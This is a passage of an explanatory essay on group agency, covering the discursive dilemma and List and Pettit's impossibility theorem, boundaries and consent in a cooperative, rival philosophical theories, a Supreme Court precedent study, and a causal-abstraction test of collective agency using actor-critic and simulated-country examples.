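# How group agents form and dissolve, and what happens to the boundaries of their members

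## What are a group agent, its boundary and its members' protections?

A group agent is a group of individuals organised so that the group forms judgments and goals of its own and acts on them with some consistency. Companies, courts, trade unions, churches and states are the usual examples. A company can owe money that none of its shareholders owes, and a state can keep to a treaty after everyone who signed it has died. Philosophers study whether group agents really think and act or whether people only talk as if they did. Lawyers and political theorists study them because they own property, make contracts and hold power over their members. The members remain agents in their own right, with interests that the group may serve or override.

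### Crowds, joint action and group agents

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are (beliefs), has states representing how it would like things to be (desires or goals), and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. An animal or a robot can meet them too, because the definition requires neither a human mind nor a single body.

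Philip Pettit, who worked out much of the theory with List, emphasizes flexibility in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it copes with only one narrow kind of change, so it would be odd to call it an agent. Pettit contrasts it with a simple robot that sets bottles and glasses upright on a table. The robot has to detect which objects have fallen over, then adjust its movements to the size, shape and distance of each. It may misread a bottle in poor light or knock a glass off the edge and still count as an agent, because agency requires only that it be reliable under normal conditions.

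The pedestrians in a town centre at noon are each going somewhere, but the crowd as a whole isn't trying to do anything. In *Collective Wisdom*, List contrasts them with an expert panel or a court with several judges. Unlike the pedestrians, the panel and the court have a procedure, such as a vote, that turns their members' judgments into a joint one.

Pettit argues that people can act together towards a common aim without forming a group agent. In his example, people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. None of them can manage the rescue alone, so they form a human chain, each relying on the others. They have a plan for this rescue, but no plan for making other plans. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff edge, one could guess what helpful individuals would do, but nothing in the way the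 group is organised settles what the group would do.

A swimming club is a group agent because how it would respond to new circumstances is roughly settled, and remains so when the committee changes. Its purposes last beyond any particular afternoon, and it has a committee and rules for deciding what to do when the pool closes or the money runs out.

Joint action also happens outside emergencies. List's examples include striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. In both cases, the individuals are still the ones acting. Pettit counts unions as group agents, so workers on a picket line can be taking part in a joint action and also belong to a group agent, the union that called the strike.

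List allows for deep and lasting conflict among a group agent's members over what the group should aim at, so long as treating the group as an agent is still needed to explain what it does. A voting rule does not guarantee a coherent group, because majority votes by individually consistent members can add up to an inconsistent set of group judgments, a problem theorists call the discursive dilemma.

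Ants and bees contribute to their colonies more or less automatically. People, by contrast, take part in group agents intentionally, Pettit argues, knowing that they play a role in something larger and accepting that others play theirs. But they need not take part voluntarily. A worker who joins a company because the alternative is starvation is a full member, though perhaps an unwilling one. Membership is therefore weak evidence that someone agreed to join a group, and even weaker evidence that they agree to what it does to them.

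### Boundaries and Markov blankets

An agent's boundary separates it from its surroundings and controls what passes in and out. This general form of the idea owes much to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch 2023) describes a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network firewall, a national border and the lasting separation of two social groups. The social groups need no physical barrier between them, as long as little of what happens in one affects the other.

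The mathematical version of this idea is the Markov blanket, a notion from statistics. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, illustrate it with two pendulums that hang from one movable beam. The swing of each pendulum shifts the beam slightly, the beam passes the motion on, and the two fall into step. Anyone who watches the first pendulum can therefore infer a good deal about the second. But anyone who already knows how the beam is moving learns nothing further about the second pendulum by looking at the first. All the influence between them runs through the beam, and the beam is their Markov blanket. In notation, where *p* stands for probability and the upright bar for "given":

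*p*(inside, outside | blanket) = *p*(inside | blanket) × *p*(outside | blanket)

Given the state of the blanket, inside and outside are independent.

Kirchhoff and colleagues divide a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, makes the same distinction between a passive and an active boundary. An invented example shows how this might apply to a group. Nine bakers own a bakery as a workers' cooperative, with one share and one vote each. Orders, flour deliveries and letters from the tax office come in through the cooperative's passive boundary, while bread, payments and public statements go out through its active boundary.

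Real boundaries leak, so Critch asks only for an approximate blanket and proposes a way to measure the leaks. Infiltration is how much the state of the outside world helps to predict a system's next internal state and next action when everything about the system, including its boundary, is already known. Exfiltration is the same leak in the other direction. For example, a listening device in the bakers' meeting room would let a rival hear deliberations that the cooperative had not chosen to publish. A boundary is perfect when both quantities are zero. No cooperative comes near that, so somebody has to decide how much a boundary can leak and still count as one.

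A Markov blanket is not enough to make something an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues concede that pendulums have one, and they call a system "autonomous" only if it can choose between actions based on their probable consequences. Critch also adds a condition, which is that the system must make decisions that keep it and its boundary in existence.

Groups pose a further difficulty because the blanket depends on which variables one puts into the model. The bakery's front door, its payroll and its entry in the companies register may each suggest a different boundary. A courier who drives for the bakery every morning under a separate contract could be counted as inside or outside. Statistics can show how closely the courier's day depends on the bakery's, but not whether the courier may see the accounts, which is a question about rights.

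### Two boundaries around one member

A protection is a right or rule that forbids others from crossing an agent's boundary without its consent. Critch gives examples of the same norm for a person, "You should get my consent before entering my home", and for a group, that one company should not have free access to another's bank accounts.

Something can cross a boundary without violating it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, paramecia named Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex opens its boundary first, without interrupting Bailey's decision process, and Bailey then decides to open its own. The DNA that enters Bailey doesn't violate Bailey's boundary, because Bailey's own decision process let it in.

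This becomes harder with a group agent, because there are two ways of deciding. Ana, one of the nine bakers, has her own boundary, which includes her body, her home, her medical records and what she keeps to herself. The cooperative's boundary surrounds hers and includes its locked premises, its bank account and its recipes. There is a precedent in biology, where cells sit inside organs and organs inside organisms, and Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that each keeps its own Markov blanket within the larger one. They describe two complementary tendencies in such systems, in which the parts integrate into a whole and each part preserves its autonomy. The comparison is limited, because a liver cell belongs to one liver, whereas Ana may also belong to a church, a union and a state, whose boundaries cut across one another.

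The rule "do not cross an agent's boundary without its consent" forbids different things depending on whose boundary it covers. Ana consents by agreeing, but the cooperative consents by majority vote, so it can consent while some of its members refuse.

| What happens | If only the cooperative's boundary counts | If only the members' own boundaries count |
|---|---|---|
| The bakers vote seven to two to give an insurer all nine members' medical records | No violation: the cooperative consented | A violation against the two who refused |
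| Ana sells the cooperative's sourdough recipe to a rival | A violation: the cooperative did not consent | No violation: Ana consented, and the rival took nothing private from anyone else |
| The manager searches Ana's bag at work against her will | No violation: nobody crossed the outer boundary | A violation against Ana |

The third row is the most troubling. If only the outer boundary counts, whatever a group does to its members is an internal matter, and the rule forbids none of it.

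An obvious repair is to count both boundaries, but this works only if some matters are for the member to decide and others for the group. If every act that touches a member needs that member's consent as well as the group's, each baker can veto shifts, wages and the choice of oven, and the cooperative can hardly act. Medical records seem to be a matter for the member, and ovens for the group. Much else is open to dispute, including who decides which matters belong to whom.

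Consent also leaves some moral questions unsettled. In online comments on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a survey of work that includes proposals to define safe AI partly by its respect for boundaries, one reader objected that a surgeon rightly cuts into a patient. The compiler replied that the patient has consented, but also held that consent does not excuse every crossing. Consent cannot justify the reader's other example, killing Hitler in 1940, and the compiler wondered whether the theory might have to permit some violations to prevent more of them. A rule about boundaries is better read as a strong presumption than as the whole of ethics.

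### Forming, merging, splitting and dissolving

So far the cooperative has held still. Group agents change, and four kinds of change redraw the boundaries around their members.

The first is forming, as when nine bakers with separate market stalls start a cooperative. They agree on rules, open a joint account and hand over their ovens. This creates a new outer boundary, and some of what lay behind each baker's own boundary now lies behind the common one. Ana, for example, can no longer decide alone to sell the oven she handed over.

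Suppose the bakery later merges with a café that is also a cooperative. Their two outer boundaries become one, and the café's staff gain a vote on the bakers' working hours. Critch mentions that living systems sometimes merge, and by the same reasoning as for the paramecia, a merger that both sides choose violates neither side's boundary. But if the bakers approved it by seven votes to two, two of them now belong to a group they voted against joining.

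A group agent can also split. Suppose four members of a nine-person bakery cooperative run its second shop across town and want to make it a cooperative of their own. A new boundary must then divide what was inside the old one, and someone must decide which ovens, debts and customers go with the four. The five who stay may object that the four had no right to take the second shop.

A cooperative dissolves when its members vote to close it, pay what it owes and share out the rest. The outer boundary disappears, but each of the nine bakers keeps their own. A group can also dissolve without anyone choosing it. Pettit points out that a group whose votes contradict one another has to revise at least one of them, and that if nobody will give way, it fails as a group and may have to break up. The nine bakers might reach that point while the register still listed the bakery as the owner of its ovens,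 in which case the legal boundary would remain after the agent it was meant to protect was gone.

A single departure is usually none of these. If Ana leaves and another baker replaces her, the cooperative carries on, though Ana may lose a great deal by going.

When a group agent forms, merges, splits or dissolves, does the change require the consent of the group, of each member, or of both? What protections do members keep against the group and against outsiders, both while they belong to it and after it ends?

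## When do several people count as one agent?

A group can consent only if it can form a judgment that counts as its own. Voting is the obvious way to do this, but it can lead to the discursive dilemma, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in the 1980s in courts with several judges.

### Three judges and three workers

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) starts from one of Kornhauser and Sager's cases, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

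| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. If the court announced the majority view on all three questions, it would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The dilemma arises because Judges 1 and 3 find a contract and Judges 2 and 3 find a breach, so only Judge 3 finds both.

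The court can avoid the contradiction by counting only some of the votes. Under conclusion-based voting, it counts the votes on liability, and the defendant wins two to one. Under premise-based voting, it counts the votes on the contract and the breach and infers liability from the results, so the defendant loses. The verdict therefore depends on the voting method, even when the three judges' opinions stay the same.

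In the second case, the employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them can bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
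| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The group unanimously rejects the sacrifice under conclusion-based voting but accepts it under premise-based voting, because each premise wins two to one. A group that votes seven to two consents over the objections of two members, but here the group would consent over the objections of all its members.

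That sounds absurd, but the alternative has a drawback too. List and Pettit point out that groups often have to justify their actions to members and outsiders. If the workers reject the guard and a colleague is later electrocuted, they will have to explain why they did nothing about a danger that most of them thought serious, when most also thought the guard would work and the price was bearable. They could instead keep the "no" and give up one of the premises, but the votes don't show which one to give up.

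The questions can come up months apart. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well oppose this, leaving the party with three policies that each have majority support but can't all fit in a balanced budget.

### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that some cleverer rule than majority voting would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a very broad kind can. An aggregation rule, in their sense, takes in each member's whole set of judgments on an agenda of connected propositions and gives back one set of judgments for the group. They ask that the group's set have the same three virtues that they assume in each member's:

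- It is complete: for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation.
- It is consistent: it never contains both.
- It is deductively closed: if its contents entail another proposition on the agenda, it contains that one too.

They then place three conditions on the rule. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed sets of judgments that the members might hold. Anonymity requires that it make no difference which member holds which set. Systematicity requires that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. Majority voting on each issue meets all three conditions, as do unanimity rules and two-thirds rules.

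The theorem concerns any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two independent propositions *P* and *Q*, the conjunction "*P* and *Q*", and its negation. No aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always gives such a group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

The proof is short. Write *N*(*X*) for the number of members who accept a proposition *X*. By systematicity, only the pattern of yes and no on *X* matters. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who says yes. Only the number is left, so:

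if *N*(*X*) = *N*(*Y*), the group accepts *X* if and only if it accepts *Y*.

Suppose three members hold the judges' opinions, with *P* for "there was a contract" and *Q* for "there was a breach". Two accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept "not both *P* and *Q*". The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*" as well, which contradicts "not both *P* and *Q*". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", because it has not accepted the negation. But "*P* and *Q*" entails *P*, which the group has not accepted, so the rule fails in both cases.

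The proof extends to any odd number of members above three by adding members in pairs, where one accepts *P*, *Q* and their conjunction and the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one vote for and one vote against each proposition, so the majorities don't change. An even-numbered group can split in half over "*P* and *Q*". The conjunction and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

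Changing the threshold doesn't help because the proof doesn't depend on majorities. But the theorem only rules out a guarantee that the problem will never arise. A cooperative whose members mostly agree might vote for decades without encountering it.

### Ways out

Since the theorem is valid, a group that wants coherent judgments has to give something up. List and Pettit consider what happens if a group drops each of the three conditions and three virtues in turn.

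A group can do without universal domain if its members' opinions happen to fit a certain pattern. Suppose the members can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. If their number is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that person's and are just as consistent. The three judges can't be arranged this way. With Judge 3 in the middle, the only vote for liability comes from the middle, and with either of the others there, one of the premises has its supporters at both ends. Discussion might bring members' opinions closer to this pattern, but a group can't rely on it.

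Dropping anonymity means giving someone more authority than the rest. If one member dictates the group's judgments, they are as consistent as that member's own. A milder version lets a chairperson or a board step in only when the group's votes contradict one another, subject to appeal. List and Pettit think many companies implicitly work this way, with shareholders able to revolt. A group also departs from anonymity if it lets each member alone decide certain private matters, but this arrangement has its own problem, which economists call the liberal paradox.

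Premise-based voting drops systematicity, because the group votes on some propositions and derives the others. It works well if everyone agrees on which propositions are the premises, but people often don't. One worker may start from how serious the danger is. Another may be more certain that the company can't ask for a pay cut than of anything about electrical guards, and may revise the premises to fit that conclusion. Whoever decides which questions count as premises can then decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind or vote.

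A group can also give up completeness and accept only what nearly everyone accepts. If there are *k* propositions to vote on (counting a proposition and its negation as one), the group stays consistent provided it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. For nine bakers voting on *P*, *Q* and their conjunction, that means more than two thirds, or at least seven votes. At most two bakers then reject any one of the group's judgments, so at most six reject at least one of the three. At least three bakers therefore accept all of them, and since each baker's views are consistent, the group's are too. But the group has no view on any question where seven can't agree. Under this rule, none of the propositions would pass among the three judges, even though a court has to give a verdict.

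The group's remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to refuse to draw the consequences of what it has accepted. List and Pettit call both unattractive, since the resulting judgments could hardly guide anyone's action.

Their later book, *Group Agency* (2011), describes a more flexible method, the straw-vote procedure. The group votes on each issue and checks whether the results fit together. If they don't, it votes again on which of its judgments to revise. This looks closer to what thoughtful people do when they notice a contradiction. But Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* that courts don't take a second vote of this kind, and that when there are three or more possible revisions, majorities can go round in a circle, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

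### Why the members' views on one issue are not enough

Suppose the court uses premise-based voting. In the original case, only one of the three judges, Judge 3, thinks the defendant liable, and the court finds the defendant liable. Now suppose the other two judges each believe there was neither a contract nor a breach. Judge 3 is still the only one who thinks the defendant liable, but neither premise now has a majority, so the court finds the defendant not liable. The court's view on liability differs between the two cases, although each judge's view on liability is the same in both.

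Philosophers say that one thing supervenes on another if the first can't change unless the second does. Given the voting procedure, the court's judgment on liability supervenes on the judges' whole sets of judgments, because anyone who knew all nine answers could work out the verdict. The judges' views on liability alone don't determine it. List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgments must generally depend on its members' judgments in this way, set by set rather than proposition by proposition. The group needs nothing mysterious beyond its members, but its opinion on a question can differ from theirs.

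Don Ross doubts that even this much dependence is necessary. In *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), Ross suggests that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' behavioural dispositions is probably enough ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). For instance, an ordering system that refuses any purchase the bakery can't pay for might keep the bakery's spending in line with its income, even though no baker has a view about the total. If Ross is right, asking every member for their opinions may miss part of what makes the group coherent.

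### Rival accounts of group agency

Flanagan distinguishes things a group does with everyone's agreement, such as volunteers painting a house, from things it does while its members disagree, such as deciding a case. Two of the best-known theories were made for the first kind.

Margaret Gilbert starts from two people out for a walk together. If one turns down a side road without a word, the other has a right to complain. Gilbert explains this right by a joint commitment, which the two make by each openly expressing readiness to walk as a body, and which neither can cancel alone. The right to complain is the best argument for her theory, because people may drop their own plans whenever they like. If the walk were just two plans that happened to match, it's hard to see what the one who left did wrong. A critic can answer that letting down someone who is relying on you is generally wrong, with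 or without a joint commitment. Gilbert also thinks that people coerced into a joint commitment can still be bound by it, so a person can be bound to a group without having joined it freely.

Michael Bratman tries to explain shared intention using only the planning that people already do for themselves. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint the house red all over and the other blue all over, their plans don't fit together. The account is attractive because it needs no new kind of mental state.

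In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden argue that accounts of this type struggle to distinguish cooperation from cases in which each person simply does what is best given what the others are doing. Two strangers who keep to the same side of the road because each expects the other to do so are coordinating, but they aren't obviously doing anything together. For Gold and Sugden, the difference lies in how people reason. Members of a team ask "What should we do?" and then each does their part.

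Peter French's 1979 theory of corporations explains better than any of this how a board can act on a decision that four of its nine members opposed. A company has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. When people follow the structure, their separate acts also amount to an act of the company, done for the company's reasons. French's strongest point is that those reasons may be nobody's personal reasons. One director might vote for a new factory to please a friend and another to get home early, while the company builds it to enter a new market, as its policy and minutes show. But a decision structure doesn't by itself prevent the company from adopting contradictory policies, and the theorem still applies to the decisions that French's theory attributes to the group.

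Kirk Ludwig, by contrast, denies that there is any agent here apart from the people. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* explains that, on his view, members of a committee hold conditional intentions of the form "I will support this if the majority votes for it". When the vote goes through, all of them intend to support the result, including those who voted against. The committee's act is one event with many agents. Any mind attributed to the committee may contain very little, and none of the connected beliefs that people expect of one another. The best argument for this view is that a group mind adds nothing if the members' attitudes and the voting rule already explain everything the committee does.

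Flanagan uses the discursive dilemma to argue for individualism. List and Pettit reason in their book that groups have rational intentions, that no rule short of dictatorship can be relied on to produce them from the members' attitudes, and therefore that some group intentions aren't fixed by any such rule. Flanagan agrees that group intentions can't all be both rational and fixed by such a rule, but rejects the claim that they are all rational. A group can't report its intentions first-hand, as a person with special access to their own mind can, so the only way to find out what it intends is to look at its members' attitudes and apply the rule. If that's right, nobody could ever recognise a group intention that wasn't fixed by a rule, and the dilemma shows that some group intentions aren't rational.

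The weak point is probably the claim about testimony. According to Pettit, members of a group agent accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice they construct together, which enables the group to make and honour commitments. A company's spokesperson can announce the company's intentions before anyone has counted votes. Flanagan could answer that the spokesperson speaks for the company only because some rule authorises them, which is true, but that rule doesn't settle what they will say.

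The underlying question is the title of Sugden's review of *Group Agency*, *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012). If they needn't be, the theorem is useful for designing voting procedures but has little to do with which groups are agents. The book's own standard is less strict than perfect consistency. By that standard, people regard a group as an agent if and only if they think something is wrong when its attitudes conflict. A parliament can pass two contradictory laws and still be an agent if people treat the conflict as a mistake that somebody ought to fix. The shoppers in a market don't count as an agent by this standard, because nobody expects them to fix their disagreements.

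This lower standard seems right, though agency then depends partly on what people expect of a group, and they can expect too much. The dispute matters less to the members than one might think. Even if Ludwig is right that there are only individuals following a procedure, the procedure can still commit three workers to a pay sacrifice that all of them voted against.

### How later judges treat a divided court

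One way to test these theories is to look at how people treat a group in a discursive dilemma. The US Supreme Court is a good candidate because its nine justices publish their votes and reasons, and later judges have to decide what the Court as a whole held.

In the *Tidewater* case of 1949, five justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from the states in federal court. Three of the five relied on Congress's powers over the District. The other two thought the District counted as a state for this purpose. A majority of the Court rejected each reason, but the law stood. Some later courts followed the votes on the reasons and others followed the outcome.

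*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* derives a prediction from such cases. If the Court has a mind of its own, later judges should attribute a coherent set of reasons to it, and give a premise that only a minority of the justices accepted as much authority as the holding it supports. If the Court is no more than its majority, they should give the holding more authority than the premise, because a majority accepted the holding.

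The researchers started with a catalogue of 146 dilemma cases from 1946 to 2010 and found five in which a majority agreed on a holding but not on the premises behind it. A search with OpenAI's o3 model, which they checked by hand, brought the total to 16. They excluded two recent cases that the citation database didn't yet cover, leaving 14. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, classed each later citation as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers dropped the neutral ones. Within each case, they compared the holding, which a majority backed, with two premises that only a minority backed. One premise came from the plurality opinion, which announces the Court's judgment, and the other came from the concurrence, in which justices reach the same result for different reasons.

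| Majority-backed holding compared with | Median difference in score | 95% interval | Cases in which the holding scored higher / lower / the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| the plurality's premise | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.055 | 9 / 3 / 2 |
| the concurrence's premise | 0.030 | 0.007 to 0.141 | 11 / 2 / 1 |

The comparison with the plurality's premise matters most, because the plurality speaks for the Court when it announces the result. A test that accounts for the size of the differences gives a p-value just under 0.04 (both 0.039 and 0.036 appear in the study). If there were no real difference, a result at least this favourable to the holdings would occur about one time in 25. A joint test of whether holdings tend to beat both premises, based only on the direction of the differences, gives p = 0.073, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If ties count as losses, the p-value rises to 0.212. The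 holding beat both premises in only seven of the 14 cases.

A sample this small can reveal a pattern that is strong and regular, but this one is not. If one of the nine favourable cases had gone the other way, the joint figure would have been about 0.19 instead of 0.073. The largest single difference in the main comparison, −0.200 in *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, favoured the plurality's premise. The typical gap was 0.034, so a slight bias in how GPT-5 read the citations could also affect the result.

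The study concludes that legal practice follows an individualist logic, but its data are too weak to support that. There are few data points, and the gap of 0.034 is small. If a positive citation counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, that gap means the share of positive citations was less than two percentage points higher for the holding than for the premises. An individualist should expect a larger difference, since most of the justices didn't accept these premises. Believers in group agency may also not have to predict equal treatment. A court that stands by its majority-backed holding and takes no position on the reasons has escaped the dilemma by being incomplete, which is one of the routes that List and Pettit describe. Lawyers also have a convention for divided decisions, from *Marks v. United States* (1977), under which lower courts are supposed to look for the narrowest grounds on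 which the justices in the majority agreed to the result. Judges who follow it may discount a premise without any view on whether courts have minds.

The results are modest evidence against the idea that later judges simply supply the reasons a divided court lacked. They can't settle much about company boards or unions, whose members rarely publish their reasons. Causal tests of collective agency try to answer the question in other ways.

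### What keeps a group agent going, and what ends it

Suppose the bakery replaces one of its nine founders every year. After nine years none of them is left, but the cooperative still owes what it borrowed and its customers still expect the bread it promised. On French's account it is the same agent because its decision structure is still in place. Pettit's emphasis on commitments adds two conditions. The newcomers have to treat promises made by people they may never have met as the cooperative's own, and somebody has to be able to speak for it when a creditor calls.

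New members inherit a group's judgments as well as its debts. In the party that voted on taxes in January and on defence in June, those earlier decisions narrow the options in the September vote for members who join in August. The new members can try to overturn the decisions, but until they succeed, they are working from premises they never had a chance to reject. Turnover can also create a dilemma if each new majority's judgments are reasonable on their own but conflict with those of the previous majority.

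Looser groups are more fragile. If one of Bratman's two house painters goes home and a passer-by picks up the brush, the original shared intention ends, and the two people now painting need to form a new one. Similarly, a third person doesn't become party to the commitment between Gilbert's walkers just by walking alongside them.

A group agent ends when it can no longer form judgments and act on them. Its members may vote to dissolve it, or it may end through neglect, when members stop coming to meetings, nobody fills the vacant posts and nobody follows the written rules for making decisions. There may be no exact end date, since a group that misses one meeting is still an agent but probably isn't one after ten years without meeting, when its members have forgotten its commitments.

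More than one group can continue the rules and records of an earlier one. If the bakery splits and both shops keep the old rules, honour the old promises and consult the old minutes, each has a good claim to be the original cooperative. They can't both be the original, because they would then be a single agent with two sets of judgments that may soon disagree. Theories of group agency don't determine which shop keeps the name, so a contract or a court has to settle it.

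A takeover from inside is harder to notice. If one baker gradually comes to make every decision, the cooperative's judgments may become more consistent, but they are now that baker's judgments, and treating the cooperative as a separate agent explains little more. A buyer might instead replace all nine members in a week. The agent has plausibly survived if the new members keep the old promises and decision rules. If they abandon both, a different agent is now using the bakery's name, bank account and company registration.

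## Can group agency be measured?

Philosophers mostly decide whether a group is an agent by looking at its procedures and its members' attitudes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) looks only at behaviour. It counts a group as one agent if we can predict what the group does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The members don't need to share intentions or have made commitments to one another, so the test can apply to a jazz band, a school of fish or a set of computer programs. The paper's main concern is that several simple AI systems might accidentally combine into a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

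### Comparing two causal models

The test starts with a detailed model in which each member makes their own decisions. The model is a causal game, a diagram of causes and effects in which some variables are decisions. Each decision-maker has a utility, a number that measures how well things turn out from their point of view. For the bakery, the diagram might run from nine votes on how much to bake to the day's profit and each baker's pay. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it responds to its causes. The mechanism for Ana's vote is her policy, which may change when another mechanism does. For example, if a new tax takes half of all overtime pay, she may start voting for shorter days.

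The coarse model has one decision-maker, the cooperative, which chooses how much to bake to pursue a single goal. Two translations connect the models. One turns outcomes for the members into outcomes for the group. For example, nine votes become one decision. The other turns interventions on the members into interventions on the group. For example, a tax on each baker's overtime becomes a higher cost of labour for the cooperative.

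One can now intervene on the members, see what happens and translate the result. Or one can translate the intervention first and see what the single agent does. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both routes always lead to the same place. With *y* for the intervention on the members, ω(*y*) for its translation and τ for the translation of outcomes, the requirement is:

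*p*(τ(outcome) | members under *y*) = *p*(outcome | group under ω(*y*))

This must hold for every intervention that has a translation. In a stricter version, every intervention on the group must also correspond to something one could do to the members. If the coarse model passes, and its one decision-maker always does what best serves its goal in the circumstances, the members form a collective agent.

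The test relies on interventions because past behaviour alone is weak evidence. If the bakery has made 300 loaves a day for years, it may be maximising profit or just sticking to habit. To find out, someone would have to change the price of flour and see whether the bakery changes how much it bakes.

### Two parts that pursue a goal neither has

The first example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In an actor-critic program, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, while the critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. The program as a whole seems to aim at the reward, although neither part does.

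Suppose action A leads to a good state 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts that the probability of reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for B, so the actor chooses B. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that maximised expected reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match whatever the probabilities are, so actor and critic together form an agent whose goal is the reward.

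The proof solves a puzzle from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). By a standard method of reading incentives from a causal diagram, neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world. The combined agent does have one, which explains the program's behavior. *Discovering Agents* had suggested the one-agent model but hadn't justified it.

Members can share a goal and still fail the test. For example, two members might both get 1 if they both choose left, 2 if they both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. If each does what is best given the other's choice, they can get stuck on left, because whoever switches alone gets nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick right, so the one-agent model gives the wrong prediction. The two do pass if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt. This difference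 is close to the one Gold and Sugden draw between responding to what others do and asking "What should we do?"

### Why a constant goal makes anything an agent

If we allow goals under which all outcomes are equally good, even a doorstop counts as an agent, because whatever it does is optimal. This description is never wrong, but we can't use it to predict what the doorstop will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behavior differs between at least two circumstances.

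That excludes the doorstop, but not a committee that changes its policy in no particular direction whenever the tax law changes. Under a constant goal, which values every outcome equally, each of those policies is still as good as any other. To exclude the committee as well, someone has to restrict the goals to ones that rule out some behaviour, and the definition doesn't specify which goals those are.

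The framework can also show that a group is not an agent. Under the stricter version of the test, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes policy, whatever happens to the mechanisms around them. This result holds only if the coarse model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. An office therefore fails the test if its staff apply a fixed rulebook and would keep applying it after it stopped serving any purpose. This is awkward for French's theory, in which following an internal decision structure is what makes a company act, though French could reply that real companies revise their rulebooks.

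### Five simulated countries

Real groups rarely behave exactly like one agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is:

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

Here *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home and suffer from the world's total. The researchers intervene by lowering *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. In the coarse model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, and does what is best for it given what the others do. The researchers train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' tastes into changes in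 the country's, then test it on 500 new interventions.

The study tests three voting methods. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, citizens report their utilities, payments between them make truthful reporting each citizen's best strategy, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country. The baseline is a forecast that pollution will stay at its pre-intervention level.

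| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The 95.0% is expected because the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method adds up the citizens' utilities, and a sum of functions of this form has the same form, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The median result is more interesting because nothing guarantees it. Each citizen has one favourite level of pollution, and the country follows the citizen with the median favourite, but who that is can change as tastes change.

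Even so, I would not read much into the 88.6%.

 

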